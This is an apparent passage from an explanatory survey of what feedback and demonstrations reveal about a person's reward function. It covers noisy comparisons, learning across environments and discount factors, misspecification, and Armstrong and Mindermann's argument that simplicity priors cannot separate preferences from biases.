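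| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | Nothing |
| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | Potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting state |
| Noiseless comparisons of clips | The scale of the rewards, and sometimes much more about their sizes |
| Choices between lotteries over whole episodes | The scale of the rewards, and the same potential shaping as for noisy comparisons of episodes |

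Noisy comparisons reveal more than noiseless ones because the rate of mistakes shows how far apart two options are. This advantage requires that the mistakes follow the Boltzmann model exactly and that comparisons are repeated often enough to measure the mistake rate. The result for clips also assumes that people can compare clips of very different lengths, including an empty one.

Even if the robot stays in the same environment, it may not learn enough from noiseless comparisons to act optimally. When actions have random results, the robot has to weigh a likely small loss against an unlikely large one, and it can't do that from the order of the outcomes alone.

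The two reward functions for the full tray agree only when the chance of a spill is 10%. On a wet floor where half of all full trays spill, carrying one has an average reward of 0 under the correct function and 4 under the false one. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the chances of an action's results change, the reward learned from demonstrations can then be wrong by any amount. Their proof requires rewards that depend on an action's result, not just on the state and the action.

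They also prove that combining two kinds of feedback reduces ambiguity when each reveals something the other doesn't. They suggest collecting feedback in several environments because most kinds leave similar ambiguities within a single environment.

### Learning from more than one environment

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show how much a second environment can help. Their model is closely related to the Boltzmann model, and its rewards depend on the state and the action. In one environment, the reward functions that fit the person's behaviour π are exactly those of the form:

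R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × average of v(s′)

The function v is the total value of being in each state, and the demonstrations do not constrain it. On an office floor with 400 squares and four possible moves from each, there are 1,600 rewards to infer. The four choice probabilities at each square add up to 1, so even unlimited demonstrations determine only 1,200 independent numbers. The other 400, one for each square, have to come from the prior or some other assumption.

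A person's choice can be hard to interpret because an action may be attractive for its immediate reward or for what it leads to. Suppose a person steers the robot through either the kitchen or the corridor. The kitchen route has an immediate advantage of g and leads one step later to a desk worth x, while the corridor leads to a desk worth nothing. With β at 1, the log odds of choosing the kitchen are g + γx. If the log odds are 2.8 and γ is 0.9, g could be 1 and x could be 2, or g could be 2.8 and x could be 0.

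Now suppose a less patient person has the same reward function but a γ of 0.5, and their log odds are 2.0. Only a g of 1 and an x of 2 fit both people. Cao and colleagues prove that two people with different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, usually reveal the whole reward function except for a constant added to every reward. If the difference is small, however, the estimate is sensitive to error. If the second person's γ were 0.88, their log odds would be 2.76, and an error of 0.04 in the gap between the two people's log odds could double the estimate of x or reduce it to zero. The rewards of states that nobody can reach remain unknown in any case.

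*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that even two environments can be too few to identify the true reward function. If one potential in the first environment and another in the second change the true reward function into the same false one, the false one fits the behaviour in both. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the approach to more than two people.

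The system also needs an accurate model of how each person discounts the future. *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) reports that none of the standard models of behaviour is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong model of the environment. In the example, assuming a γ of 0.6 for the less patient person would change g from 1 to 0.4 and x from 2 to 2.67.

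*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies how accurately a system can estimate the least-squares solution, chosen from among the reward functions that fit. This gives the system a definite target, but the rule for choosing that solution acts as a prior. A designer who reports such an estimate should say which rule produced it.

### When the person's rationality is unknown

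All these results assume a known link between what people want and what they do. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) consider the case where this link is unknown. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed behaviour π if p(R) = π.

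If nothing is assumed about the planner, any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because some planner produces that behaviour whatever the reward function is. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the system already knows what the person would do in every situation, so observing the person in more environments doesn't help. The likelihood of the behaviour under a reward function is an average over planners, so it is undefined without a prior over planners. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the robot does, some compatible reward function makes its loss at least half of the largest possible loss.

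When there are too many explanations, scientists often prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. They give three degenerate pairs, which fit the behaviour perfectly but are no use for learning what the person wants.

| Planner | Reward function | What the pair implies about the person |
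|---|---|---|
| Outputs the observed behaviour, whatever the reward function | 0 for everything | Wants nothing and acts by rote |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Wants to do exactly what they do, and is perfectly rational |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Hates everything they do, and always makes the worst choice |

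The degenerate pairs are simple because two short instructions can produce each of them from any compatible pair. The first applies the planner to the reward function to get the behaviour, and the second constructs the degenerate pair from that behaviour. So if the shortest compatible pair takes 10,000 bits and the two instructions together take 100, no degenerate pair needs more than 10,100 bits.

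A similar argument applies to −R, the negative of the true reward function R. If a planner that maximises R fits the behaviour, so does one that minimises −R, and specifying the second planner and its reward function takes only a few extra instructions to reverse both signs. A simplicity prior therefore barely distinguishes what a person wants from what they want to avoid.

The same thing can happen in the Bradley-Terry model, where the answers depend only on β multiplied by the reward gap. A β of 1 with a gap of 2 predicts the same answers as a β of −1 with a gap of −2. If the priors on β and on the gap are both symmetric around zero, each ranking of the two options keeps a probability of 50%, whatever the person chooses. Designers avoid this by requiring β to be positive, which assumes that people tend to choose what they prefer.

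### How far the simplicity argument goes

The argument depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the true pair has the code "0" and every other pair has a very long code. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the result to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as applying a planner or reversing a sign add at most a small number of bits, c. How small c must be is a matter of judgement, and they note that there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

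They also consider other measures of simplicity. Counting running time doesn't remove the first degenerate pair, because that pair takes about as long to run as the behaviour. The other two also remain if the planner can read the reward function's program. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would exclude all three, but a mixture that uses one degenerate pair in some situations and another elsewhere could still meet that requirement.

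The claim that the true pair is more complex than the degenerate ones is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for it by noting that a realistic pair has to specify when and how much each bias affects the person. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that people disagree about what is rational, and that philosophers and economists have searched for a simple account of rationality without success.

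This evidence shows that the true pair is complex, but it doesn't show that a simpler pair would produce the same behaviour. If the behaviour came from a real planner pursuing goals, the shortest way to describe it might be to describe the planner and its goals. The degenerate pairs would then have slightly longer descriptions. A standard simplicity prior halves a pair's probability for every extra bit, so ten extra bits would make a degenerate pair about a thousand times less probable than the true one.

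The same reasoning also seems to count against Occam's razor in physics, because a physicist could propose an empty initial state and a single law that lists everything that ever happens. But physicists can often run a new experiment for which two theories predict different results. No behavioural experiment can distinguish two pairs that produce the same behaviour in every situation, so the choice between them depends entirely on the prior.

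The objection is also weaker for the opposite reward function. Engineers routinely write programs that minimise costs, and these are about as long as programs that maximise rewards. Which kind is a few bits shorter depends on the programming language, so the difference is poor evidence about what a person wants.

### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs normative assumptions about which goals are plausible or what counts as rational, and that it cannot learn these from observation alone. They don't consider the problem hopeless, because people often agree about one another's goals and mistakes and so must share such assumptions.

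They call Shah and colleagues' method for learning a person's biases a promising first attempt. Its results fit the theorem, because the version without known rewards failed almost completely unless it started by assuming the person was competent.

Looking inside the decision process may also help. In an example from the paper, Alice calls a bet in poker, either to win money or to flatter Bob by losing to him. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation. If she estimates the odds from the cards, she probably wants the money, and if she looks for signs in Bob's manner that he will win, she probably wants to please him. But the observer first has to assume what the parts of her reasoning refer to.

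In *Learning human preferences*, Stuart Armstrong (2020) argues that how serious the theorem is depends on how many normative assumptions a system needs. He thinks it is neither irrelevant in practice nor a reason for general scepticism. In an optimistic scenario, people label a few examples of biases and preferences, and the system can then make sense of psychology papers, novels and other writing about what people want. Without those labels, it could treat the same texts as mere behaviour, as we might treat a dishonest politician's speeches.

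In a pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled to separate with a few labels. Armstrong points out that being influenced by an irrelevant number is formally similar to having a taste for something, while other biases look quite different from both. A system might then classify the labelled examples correctly but make large mistakes elsewhere. Greater intelligence wouldn't fix this. Armstrong gives no evidence about which scenario is closer to the truth.

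In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. Someone late for a meeting might steer the robot over the carpet, then watch a recording and say it should have gone round. If the person's preferences were the same both times, the difference must come from bias. Martin expects this comparison to reduce the number of assumptions but not eliminate them, and proposes experiments to measure how often actions and approval differ. When they differ, someone still has to judge whether the hurried choice or the later verdict is closer to what the person wants.
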